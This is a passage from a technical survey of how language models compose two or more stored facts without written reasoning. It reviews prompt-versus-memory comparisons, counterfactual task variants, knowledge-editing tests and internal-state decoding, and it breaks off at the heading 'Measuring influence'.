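Large models learn under very different conditions. Wang and colleagues' model went through its training data more than a thousand times before it composed reliably, while a large model goes through most documents only a few times, although a famous fact may appear in thousands of them. Every entity in the random worlds also has the same number of outgoing relations, whereas in ordinary text a few countries and celebrities serve as bridges far more often than anything else.

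Real facts can also be much sparser than the random ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* puts the ratio needed for grokking at about 5.4 and cites an estimate of only about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA. Yet GPT-4o answered more than 80% of the SOCRATES questions whose bridge is a country, even though these figures, taken literally, would suggest that a model trained on such facts can't learn to compose. Web text may contain far more composed statements about countries than a question set does, or the threshold may not apply to large models trained on varied text. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary guidance" for explaining large models.

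Some results from pretrained models fit the pattern of the four splits. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on two synthetic facts in separate documents. Neither fact had appeared in a composed example, as in OO, and the models failed to combine them. Their semi-synthetic questions resemble OI, since the real second fact could have served as a second hop many times in pretraining, and the models had some success on these. The looped model's result also makes it more plausible that looping contributes to GPT-6 Astra's scores, which Subramani suspects but didn't test.

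Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's experiment with fictional mayors fits this pattern less well. As in IO, the new fact came second and had never appeared in a composed example, yet OLMo-7B ranked the correct mayor far above chance. A general tendency to repeat new names can't explain this, because the other candidates were also newly taught names. The ranking test is lenient, but the result suggests that pretraining can prepare a model to use a new fact as the second hop, which the small models never learned to do from single facts alone.

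## Facts in the prompt compared with facts in the weights

A model that fails a two-hop question about facts it learned in training may be unable to join facts at all, or it may be unable to retrieve them. Putting the facts in the prompt helps separate these explanations. Suppose a prompt states that the performer of "Tolvane" is Maro Quill and that Maro Quill's spouse is Edda Brinn, then asks for the spouse of the performer of "Tolvane". The model has to link the two facts but doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. If it succeeds here and fails similar questions from memory, it can follow a two-fact chain but has difficulty when the facts are in its weights rather than in the prompt.

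The location of the facts affects more than recall. A transformer can attend to the prompt in every layer, but by the time it needs a fact stored in its weights, it may already have passed the layers that store it. A longer prompt also gives the model more positions at which to compute. For example, it can connect Edda Brinn with "Tolvane" while processing the sentence about the marriage, before it reaches the question. The gap between the two scores therefore measures the total effect of having the facts in the weights, not how much each of these differences contributes.

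### Controls for facts in the prompt

If the prompt contains only the two facts about "Tolvane", a model can answer "Edda Brinn" just because hers is the only name at the end of a chain. The experimenter therefore adds decoy chains that use the same relations but start from other songs.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, measured the effect of decoys. They filled templates with artificial names, stating for example that a species belongs to a genus and the genus to a family. Adding one decoy chain halved the probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the correct answer. With up to five chains in the prompt, the model gave the correct ending about the same probability as each of the wrong ones, so its success without decoys had shown only that it could recognize the end of a chain.

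To see how a model might do this, they trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains. It first learned to pick one of the five endings at random. It could tell an ending from a bridge because a bridge appears in two facts, once in second place and once in first. After about 800 training steps, it abruptly learned to follow the right chain:

1. In the first layer, the position of each entity receives a copy of the entity before it in the same fact.
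2. In the second layer, the entity in the question finds the bridge that carries its copy.
3. In the third layer, the bridge finds the ending in the same way.

Each further hop needs another layer.

With d decoys, a model that only recognizes endings is right 1/(d + 1) of the time, which is 50% for one decoy and 6% for sixteen. This baseline holds only if each decoy has as many facts as the real chain, because the end of the only three-fact chain would stand out. The memory questions also need the same number of hops as the prompt questions.

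The order of the facts in the prompt also matters. If the facts of a chain always appear next to each other, the model can answer with the last name in the group without following the links. Guo and colleagues let the chains interleave, but they always put a chain's first fact before its second, so their models may have relied on that order. Shuffling all the facts would prevent this.

Invented names keep the model from answering from memory, though they can also change how well it reads the prompt.

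### The ImplicitHop comparison

*ImplicitHop*, from a team at the California Institute of Technology, applies most of these controls to chains of one to six facts. The team took 30 Wikidata relations that have a single value for each entity, such as director, founder, father and birth year. They followed random paths between popular entities and kept 200 chains of each length. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if one entity's name contained the name of a later one.

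They then asked questions about these chains in three conditions, with the models' reasoning mode turned off. The table gives the range for the three main models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

| Source of the facts | Names | Decoy chains | Accuracy at six hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Invented | 16 | 4–29% |
| Memory | Real | None | 2–6% |
| Prompt and memory | Real | 16 | 36–71% |

For each model, the memory condition included only chains in which that model answered every single-hop question correctly. At two hops, all three models composed 100% of the chains from the prompt but 37–64% from memory. At four or more hops, no model composed more than 12% from memory. Composition from the prompt declined later, with every model staying at 94% or above up to three hops. Kimi then fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while the other two reached chance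 by five or six.

Unreliable recall could explain the two-hop result for memory, but not the four-hop result. A model that linked facts perfectly but recalled each one only 80% of the time would score 64% at two hops and 41% at four, which is more than three times the highest four-hop score observed. Later steps must therefore be harder than earlier ones, as we would expect if the model runs out of layers for looking up the next fact.

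### How far the comparison supports its conclusion

The filter on direct Wikidata links is much weaker than a search of training text. For example, one *ImplicitHop* question is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It passes the filter because Wikidata has no direct link from a film to its director's birth year, but an article about the film could easily mention the year. A model may have learned some such answers directly. That would raise the memory score, so it can't have caused the gap and may have narrowed it. This possibility also makes 37–64% an unreliable estimate of how often the models compose facts from memory.

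The prompt condition also has sixteen decoys and the memory condition has none, which should make the prompt condition harder. But the prompt displays the correct answer, so a model that picks an ending at random will be right 6% of the time. Neither difference could plausibly produce a gap of 36 to 63 percentage points.

The two conditions also differ because the knowledge check excludes chains only from the memory condition. This doesn't matter at two hops, because a model that answers every chain from the prompt also answers every chain in any subset. It could matter at five or six hops, where the chains whose facts a model knows are probably unrepresentative. Scoring both conditions on the same chains would fix this.

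A cleaner test uses the same invented facts in both conditions, putting them in the fine-tuning text for one and in the prompt for the other. Balesni and colleagues did this with their fictional couples and also found better results with the facts in the prompt, although Llama 3 8B had only some success even then.

### Parallel real and invented worlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of invented names in *SynthWorlds*. They generated more than 6,000 linked documents from Wikidata facts, once with real names and once with invented ones. Each invented name fits the same type of entity as the original, and related names still match. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A question about the person Ryan Reynolds's city of birth is named after has an exact counterpart about Derek Veylan.

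They define the knowledge advantage as

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

and measured it on 1,200 pairs of questions that join two to four facts. Without any documents, models scored about 20 F1 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones. The near-zero score confirms that the renaming removed nearly all help from memory. The 20 points are not a measure of composition, because they can include stored answers and guesses.

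When the prompt contained ten documents, including all the necessary ones, models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. When a search system had to find the documents first, models again did better with real names, by a slightly larger margin than without documents. This was partly because the search system, which also used a language model, worked less well on invented names. In an experiment that combines searching with reading, a failure to find a fact can therefore look like a failure to use it.

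In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found that models perform worse when names are invented. They turned 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics into templates, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing names, numbers and dates. Rules kept the replacements consistent, so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals.

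All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Accuracy also fell on questions that only required copying a detail from the text, so difficulty joining facts doesn't explain all of the loss.

The difference from *SynthWorlds* may come from the texts. Gu and colleagues generated new documents for both worlds, whereas the real versions in *MemoReason* were Wikipedia passages that the models had probably seen in training. The models may find familiar passages easier to read, or they may already know the answers.

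Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models were recalling stored answers by measuring how often a wrong answer about a fictitious text was the correct answer for the real one. This happened in 1.0–3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions. But the fictitious version of a text about the Apollo program doesn't mention Apollo, so it is unlikely to trigger recall of facts about Apollo, even if the model relied on such recall when it read the original. The low rate therefore rules out frequent use of real answers to questions about fictitious texts, but it doesn't rule out recall when the model reads the real ones.

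They also criticize an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for asking different questions about real and fictitious texts, because one set may have been harder. Pairing avoids this problem. Across the two studies, invented names either made no difference to models reading a text or lowered their scores by a few points, so using real names in *ImplicitHop*'s prompt condition would probably not have narrowed the gap.

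### What the real-name condition can't separate

In the third condition of *ImplicitHop*, models could use both the prompt and their memory, and they were far more accurate at six hops than with either source alone. If the two sources gave a model two independent chances to complete the whole chain, even the best score from each would give a combined accuracy of only 33% (1 − 0.71 × 0.94). All three models scored above that.

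One explanation is that the models took some steps from the prompt and others from memory. Another is that familiar names are easier to track through six facts. A third is that a model may skip the chain and use a faint association between the head entity and the answer, too weak to produce the answer from memory but strong enough to pick it out of 17 endings in the prompt. Real names can also reveal a country or period, which would rule out many decoys. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the 36–71% can't be taken as a measure of composition from either source.

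Putting one fact in the prompt and leaving the other in the weights would be more informative. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies questions like this, in which a premise in the prompt contradicts what the model has learned and the rest of the answer depends on facts in its weights. The design could also test an explanation drawn from small models trained from scratch, that the upper layers can't retrieve a second fact unless they were trained to retrieve it. If that explanation is right, putting the second fact in the prompt should help more than putting the first there.

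### Why two hops in a random graph are harder

Another result in *ImplicitHop* seems to conflict with the 100% score. The researchers again put all the facts in the prompt, which listed connections among 50 to 60 nodes with random two-letter labels, in the form "AB-CD". The three main models could name a neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two hops away only 9–40% of the time.

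The word "exactly" is one source of difficulty. It refers to the shortest path, so the answer cannot be the starting node or one of its neighbours. A model that follows one connection and then another must also rule out these nodes.

The size of this effect follows from how the graph is built. Each pair of nodes is connected independently with the same probability, which is 3/54 for 55 nodes, so each node has three connections on average. A model that followed any two connections without checking the distance would be right roughly 60% of the time, because about a third of such walks return to the start and a few end at one of its neighbours. The exact-distance rule therefore can't explain scores of 9–40% by itself.

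The rest of the difficulty probably comes from search. In a Wikidata question, the words "the spouse of the performer of" specify which relation to follow at each step, and only one fact fits. In the graph, a node has several connections that all look the same, so the model has to choose one neighbour and continue from it. If it considers all the neighbours together, it may mix up their connections.

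The low end of the range is no better than guessing. The probability that another node is exactly two hops from the start is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p²)ⁿ⁻²)

where n is the number of nodes. The first factor is the probability that the two nodes are not connected, and the second is the probability that they share at least one neighbour. For 55 nodes this gives 14%, so naming a node at random would beat the weakest of the three models. At three hops, a random node would be right about a quarter of the time, and the models scored 12–24%.

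Other questions about the same graphs gave similar results. Models counted the nodes at two or more hops correctly in at most 16% of cases, and they were close to chance when asked whether a given node was exactly three hops away. A perfect score on named chains is therefore weak evidence that a model can do tasks in which it has to find the path itself.

### Models that can't link facts in the prompt

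Some models fail even on named chains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens. Three quarters of the models keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at all of it.

In his two-hop task, three sentences give three people's birth years. Three more sentences each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the new people. Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3% accuracy.

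With no other text in the prompt, every type of model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of that figure, even with the best of two or three training settings. Those transformers reached about 50%. If they guessed whenever they failed to follow the link, they followed it in 25% of cases (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 3 = 0.5). Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text.

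The models could read a stated birth year. When the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one, every type of model scored at least 99% without extra text. This test works like a knowledge check for facts in the prompt, and it indicates that the models failed at linking the sentences. Other wordings and attributes, such as cities and colleges, gave similar results.

The contrast with *ImplicitHop* probably comes from differences between the models. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining and put no solved examples in the prompt, whereas DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron had much more training. If a model can't link facts in its prompt, its failure to link facts from memory doesn't show that retrieval is the obstacle. The prompt condition therefore serves as a positive control, and researchers should confirm that a model passes it before interpreting the gap between prompt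 and memory results.

Allen-Zhu argues that skills like two-hop reasoning can be hard to add after pretraining, and he recommends including two-hop examples in the training text early. His evidence comes from experiments on other skills, such as correcting errors in mathematics. Evidence on two-hop questions suggests otherwise. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only 1,000 prompts, each with one decoy chain, and it then answered correctly with high probability even when the prompt contained four decoys. Base models may fail at two-hop questions more because they don't tend to follow the links than because they can't.

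### A task that is easier from the weights

Facts in the prompt are not always easier to combine than facts in the weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. Given the far end of a path, the model must write out the path from the root to that end. The first step is the hardest, because the model must choose among all the branches before it has written anything that could guide it.

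In an earlier version of the task, each prompt contained a new graph, and models failed even when the graphs were small. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used the same graph throughout and trained a model on the graph's individual connections and some of its complete paths. The model then found complete paths that were not in its training data, even when the graph was very large.

They explain this by how the model stores the connections. It learned internal representations in which nodes on the same path are similar to each other, even if they never appeared together in training, so it can pick the right branch in one step by choosing the one most similar to the far end. If it had stored only a lookup table of which nodes are neighbours, it would have to trace the path back one connection at a time.

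The result comes from artificial graphs and models trained on the same graph, so it doesn't contradict the memory scores in *ImplicitHop*. But it complicates premise 4, because these models learned useful direct links between entities that no training example had paired.

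## Changing a task so that the memorized answer is wrong

A model can answer from a direct link between two entities that no search of its training text would reveal. Experimenters can still look for its effects by using a counterfactual variant, a version of the task changed so that the original answer is wrong. If the model keeps giving the original answer, it was probably recalling that answer.

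Experimenters can change a rule, a value or a fact. For comparison, they often add a paraphrase, which changes the wording but not the answer.

| Change | Original | Variant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 27 + 35 in base 10 | 27 + 35 in base 9 | 62 becomes 63 |
| Value | Three boxes of 12 pencils | Three boxes of 14 pencils | 36 becomes 42 |
| Fact | The spouse of the performer of "Imagine" | The same question, after an edit that makes the model name another performer | Yoko Ono becomes that performer's spouse |
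| Wording only | Three boxes of 12 pencils | Twelve pencils in each of three boxes | 36 stays 36 |

A model that has memorized the exact wording should fail on the paraphrase. A model that has stored the answer under a looser description should pass the paraphrase but give the old answer to the changed versions. A model that works out the answer should get all of them right.

A model can answer a variant incorrectly for reasons other than recall. It may have ignored the change, the variant may be harder or less familiar, or an edit to the model's weights may have failed.

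### Changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, aiming for variants that need the same general procedure as the originals but give different results. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2.

Addition is the simplest case. To add 27 and 35 in base 10, a model adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6, which gives 62. In base 9, a carry stands for nine instead of ten. Twelve is one nine and three left over, so the model writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63.

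Some sums give the same digits in base 9 and base 10. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both, because neither column adds up to nine or more. About 24% of random two-digit sums in base 9 are like this, and a model that always adds in base 10 would get them right. Wu and colleagues left them out of their 1,000 test questions, so such a model would score zero.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy under the usual rule and under the changed one, with and without the request "Let's think step by step."

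| Task | Changed rule | Without the request | With the request | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 100% → 23% | 98% → 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 58% → 19% | 74% → 25% | 78–91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 74% → 50% | 88% → 54% | 100% |
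| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must share a number | 100% → 21% | 100% → 61% | 74–96% |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 79% → 6% | 98% → 9% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 94% → 74% | 99% → 83% | 97% |

The models did better than chance on most variants but much worse than on the original tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rules. They describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum, since a model can do both.

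### Understanding the new rule

The comprehension check is a simpler task that depends on the same change. For addition, Wu and colleagues asked models which number follows a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, but a model that ignored the instruction would answer 19.

Only half of the 200 check questions can reveal this mistake. The other half use numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20 is 21 in either base, so a model that ignored the instruction would still score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. Claude's score of 0.2% on base-9 addition when it wasn't asked to show steps is therefore weak evidence about whether it could have added in base 9 if it had understood the instruction.

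GPT-4 is a better test case. Even if all its mistakes on the check were in the half that matters, it would still have given the right next number for 80% of those questions, so a failure to understand base 9 can't explain most of its wrong sums.

### Difficulty and practice

A model may understand a new rule and still find it harder to apply. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't match difficulty perfectly. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. Models also get less practice with rarer versions of a task during training, and all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in the less common bases 9 and 11.

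Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, compared with almost 100% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But most of the original gap disappeared without any change to the model's weights, so the 39% score greatly understated what GPT-4 could do.

They also tested longer numbers. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. They take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, because a sum's difficulty should matter little to a model that has memorized the answer.

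A general procedure that is less reliable in base 9 could produce the same pattern. If a four-digit sum is like two independent two-digit sums, a model that gets 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9 should get 14.9% of four-digit sums right (0.386²). GPT-4 got 14.6%, so the decline from two digits to four doesn't need a separate explanation. Memorizing complete answers is also implausible for four-digit sums in base 10, since there are 81 million pairs of numbers to add.

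### Checking whether the errors are old answers

If a model relies on recall, its wrong answers to a variant should often be the right answers to the original. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether they are, but some of the tasks provide clues.

For chess, Wu and colleagues chose openings that are legal under one starting position and illegal under the other, so every wrong answer on the variant is the right answer for ordinary chess. If GPT-4 had kept applying the ordinary rules with its usual accuracy of 88%, it would have scored about 12% on the variant. It scored 54%, which is close to what guessing would give. It could also have applied the new rules to about half of the openings and the old rules to the rest. Either way, it did not recall the ordinary answer each time.

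The rotated compass gives stronger evidence that GPT-4 relies on memorized answers. It placed the three objects correctly only 6–9% of the time, while random placement would be right about 17% of the time. It probably kept using the usual directions in many cases, even though it had stated the new ones correctly in the comprehension check.

A model may also answer a variant correctly by turning it back into the familiar task, recalling the answer, and adjusting it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a logic problem about dogs that is rewritten to be about headphones. A model could internally replace "headphones" with "dogs" and use a conclusion it had memorized. Likewise, it could recall that 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and add one for the carry to get the base-9 answer, 63. A correct answer therefore shows that the model didn't simply repeat the old one, but part of it may still have come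 from memory.

### Changed values in school mathematics

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) attracted attention as evidence that language models don't reason. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Most models scored close to their original results when only the names changed, but accuracy fell more when the numbers changed. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B but larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems were in the training data, and they hypothesize that current models copy reasoning steps seen in training instead of reasoning logically.

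GSM-Symbolic treats the variation in scores between sets of questions made from the same templates as meaningful. Gemma 2 9B's best score on a set of 100 was more than 12 percentage points above its worst. But a gap of that size isn't surprising. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions would reduce this gap, but chance could still account for much of the variation.

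In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the open models, using a regression that allows some templates to be harder than others. They found a statistically significant change for only 8 models. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range didn't increase significantly. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8 models.

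When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had an effect. This suggests that some of the original drop came from calculation errors. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, however, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points is hard to detect, so a change that isn't significant may still be real. The reanalysis weakens the claim that all these models depend on memorized problems, but it doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected. The number ranges also matter for later tests built on the same templates. *LPDS* (2026) adds more names and objects but keeps the ranges from GSM-Symbolic, so it may have the same shift towards larger numbers.

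Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their largest drops in accuracy, of up to 65%, after adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This problem isn't a counterfactual variant as defined here, because the extra clause leaves the correct answer unchanged. The models weren't repeating a stored answer to it, though they may have followed a familiar pattern in which such details call for subtraction.

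### Separating recall from calculation in 11 languages

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often models gave the old answer. They used MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, and three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

These models normally write out their reasoning, but they could sometimes answer correctly with an empty reasoning section. To find out whether they had memorized those answers, Liu and colleagues selected the problems that each model had answered correctly without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They made two new versions of each problem. One changed a single number so that the answer should change, and the other paraphrased the problem but kept the answer the same.

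The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model in four of the languages.

| Language | Old answer after a number changed, no written reasoning | The same, with written reasoning | Correct after paraphrase, no written reasoning | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| German | 31% | 18% | 86% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
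| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized some answers but mostly worked out new ones. The claim about memorization may be too strong, because the old-answer rates are upper limits on memorization. About 10% of the edited problems kept the same correct answer. The rates also count a problem if any of ten attempts gave the old answer, so a model that gave it in fewer than 4% of its attempts could reach a rate of 32%.

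The second half needs more evidence, because a model that doesn't give the old answer may have found the new one or made a different mistake. The 68% of English problems without a match could include both cases. Accuracy on the edited problems would separate them.

A baseline would also help, because a calculation error can produce the old answer by chance. In the pencil example, the old answer is 36 and the new one is 42. The experimenter could count how often the model answers 48, which would be correct for boxes of 16. If 36 appears much more often than 48, memory is the likely reason. If both are equally common, the model is probably making calculation errors.

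The paraphrase results show that the models had learned more than the exact wording of the problems, but the models could still be retrieving a stored answer from a different description of the same problem. Changing the numbers tests that possibility better.

### Results for newer models

The models in the MGSM study date from 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues tested models under 30 billion parameters and left out recent ones. Therefore, neither study shows how much the largest models of 2026 rely on memorized answers to mathematics problems.

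In tests on written facts, three current models kept most of their accuracy on the questions that Tao and colleagues altered, and the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested rarely gave the answer from a real text when asked about a fictitious version of it.

Old answers were rarer on fictitious texts than in the MGSM study, but the two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues changed only one number in a possibly familiar problem. Tighidet and colleagues left far fewer cues for recall, and they reported matches with the old answer as a share of errors, not of all questions. A variant close to the original is more likely to expose recall, while one that changes most of the text better tests whether the model can answer without recall.

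### Changed facts

Researchers can change a fact stored in a model by editing its weights. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether an edit to one fact also changes the answers that depend on it. Suppose a model answers that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and an edit changes that answer to France. If the model composes facts to find the continent where the Games will be held, its answer should change from Asia to Europe.

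One part of the test has 3,000 cases, split equally among questions with two, three and four hops. Another has 1,868 cases based on real-world changes, such as a new head of state. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) notes that each case asks the same question in three wordings, so researchers can score by case or by question.

For the real-world changes, most editing methods made GPT-J state the new facts almost perfectly, but the edited model did much worse on the composed questions than the original model had. Its accuracy rose substantially when it could write out its steps. It often failed to use a new fact without writing it down. The 2026 experiments with LEGIBLE showed that more recent models can have the same problem after ordinary fine-tuning.

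### When a direct association survives an edit

In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju and colleagues tested one explanation for these failures. If a model links "the next Olympic Games" directly to "Asia", changing the host would leave that link in place, so the model could name France as the host and still answer "Asia".

They applied three editing methods to GPT-J and Llama 2 7B and divided the failures into three groups:

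- In 25–44% of cases, depending on the model and method, the model failed on a single-hop question, so the edit itself hadn't worked.
- In 15–24% of cases, the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly but gave the old composed answer to at least one of the three wordings.
- In 39–58% of cases, it answered the single-hop questions correctly but gave some other wrong answer to at least one wording.

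A case can appear in more than one group because the model may respond differently to each wording. Counted by question, the old answer made up only 21–32% of the wrong answers given after successful edits, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have greatly overestimated the effect of direct associations.

The old answers seem to be connected to training text. In cases where the model gave the old answer to all three wordings, the subject and answer appeared together more often on average, as we would expect if the model had learned a direct link between them.

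But an old answer after a successful edit doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The edit may change the model's answer to a direct question about the host without changing the internal information it uses for a longer question. The model could then still reach "Asia" by composition, using the outdated fact to identify Japan as the host and then looking up Japan's continent. The edit could also miss a second copy of the fact in the upper layers, like the copies Wang and colleagues described in small models.

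Well-known facts may also be harder to edit thoroughly, so the frequency pattern doesn't fully settle this. Cases with no co-occurrence are a useful comparison. For example, Ju and colleagues found no Wikipedia passage that mentioned both the musician Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump. If a model still named Trump as the head of state of Rivers's country after an edit to Rivers's citizenship, a direct association would be an unlikely explanation. The edit might instead have been incomplete, or the model might have guessed a famous head of state.

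Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the direct associations. They identified the internal units that contributed most to the composed answers and set them to zero, using cases whose subjects and answers often appeared together. This cut the share of cases with an old answer by 7–10 percentage points in Llama 2, but by less than 4 in GPT-J. The change in the share with a correct answer ranged from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3, so removing the old answer rarely led the model to the new one. The zeroed units may also have helped with composition, or the model may never have been able to use the edited fact in a longer question.

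### Checking an edit before interpreting the answer

An edited fact needs its own knowledge check. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores three abilities separately:

1. The model states the edited fact in response to a rephrased question.
2. It still knows the fact that the researchers didn't edit.
3. It answers the two-hop question correctly.

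Rephrasing helps show that the edit changed more than the response to one sentence. The second score shows whether the edit damaged the other fact. The test also separates 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. This matters because a model may be able to use a new fact in one position but not the other.

A model that passes these checks may still not use the edited fact when it answers the two-hop question. Researchers should therefore report the share of new answers, old answers and other errors instead of a single accuracy score. New answers are the clearest evidence that the composed answer depends on the edited fact. Old answers suggest a direct association or an incomplete edit, while other errors are weak evidence of either.

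### Which tests prevent written reasoning

Changing a task can expose memorized answers whether or not the model writes out its steps. But only results obtained without written steps are evidence about latent composition, and some tests exclude written steps better than others.

| Test | How the model answers | Relevance to latent composition |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | With or without a request to think step by step | Limited, because leaving out the request doesn't forbid written steps |
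| Mirzadeh and colleagues | After examples with written solutions | None, because the model writes its steps |
| Liu and colleagues, empty reasoning section | With a number and no reasoning text | Direct, but for arithmetic instead of linked facts |
| *MQuAKE* | With or without chain of thought | Direct only for the results without chain of thought |
| Ju and colleagues | After 16 examples without chain of thought | Direct, if the outputs contain no intermediate answer |

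Whether a model writes out its reasoning affects estimates of recall as well as composition. In the MGSM study, written reasoning lowered the largest model's rate of old answers in every language. A test that allows written reasoning can therefore make models look less dependent on memorized answers than they are when they must answer immediately. But written reasoning doesn't always help. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its accuracy on base-8 addition fell from 82% to 60%.

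## Testing whether the intermediate answer is used inside the model

Behavioural controls rule out other explanations one at a time, but they don't show that the model uses John Lennon to get from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. A shortcut that nobody thought to exclude would produce the same correct answer.

More direct evidence has to come from the model's internal state, the list of numbers that represents each input token at each layer. Researchers can make three claims about the bridge entity in that state, listed from weakest to strongest.

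| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Read the state after "the performer of Imagine" | It yields "John Lennon" |
| Influence | Change that state | The model's answer changes |
| Replacement | Put another bridge, such as Beyoncé, in Lennon's place | The model answers "Jay-Z", Beyoncé's spouse |

Almost any damage to the state could change the answer, but damage alone is very unlikely to produce "Jay-Z".

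### Decoding the bridge entity

Yang and colleagues tested for decoding on SOCRATES questions using Patchscopes, a technique that uses a model to translate its own internal states into words. They ran the test on Mistral 7B v0.3, an open model, using only questions whose two facts it could recall.

1. The model reads a two-hop question, and the researchers save its state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born".
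2. The model then reads a second prompt, which names StarCraft, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, describes each in a few words, and ends with the letter "x".
3. The researchers replace the state at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue the text.
4. If the model writes "1984", the saved state contained enough information to name the year.

They tried every combination of layers for saving and inserting the state, sampled three continuations for each, and counted a success if any of the three named the bridge. The standard second prompt describes Syria, but they replaced Syria with StarCraft because an example country might have led the model to name countries.

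The model named the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models also answer SOCRATES questions far more accurately when the bridge is a country, so they may score low on years partly because they often fail to identify the year.

Yang and colleagues treat the decoding rate as a lower limit, because a state can contain the bridge in a form that this method doesn't decode. The method may also work better for countries than for years, because all three examples in the second prompt are named things with a description, and "Japan" fits that pattern better than "1984". Running the procedure on states saved from the plain words "Japan" and "1984" would show how much of the contrast comes from the method.

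A model may not use the bridge entity to produce its answer, even when the entity can be clearly decoded. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on six models and decoded the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, including many that the models answered wrongly. The rate was 46% for both correct and incorrect answers in Llama 3 8B, and slightly higher for incorrect answers (78%) than for correct ones (75%) in Pythia 6.9B. In three of the other models, it was 6 to 15 percentage points higher for correct answers.

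This is unsurprising, because the phrase "the performer of Imagine" may produce a representation of Lennon in any sentence, whether or not it asks about his spouse. Decoding Lennon is therefore evidence that the model looked up the first fact, but not that it used the result to look up the second.

### Measuring influence

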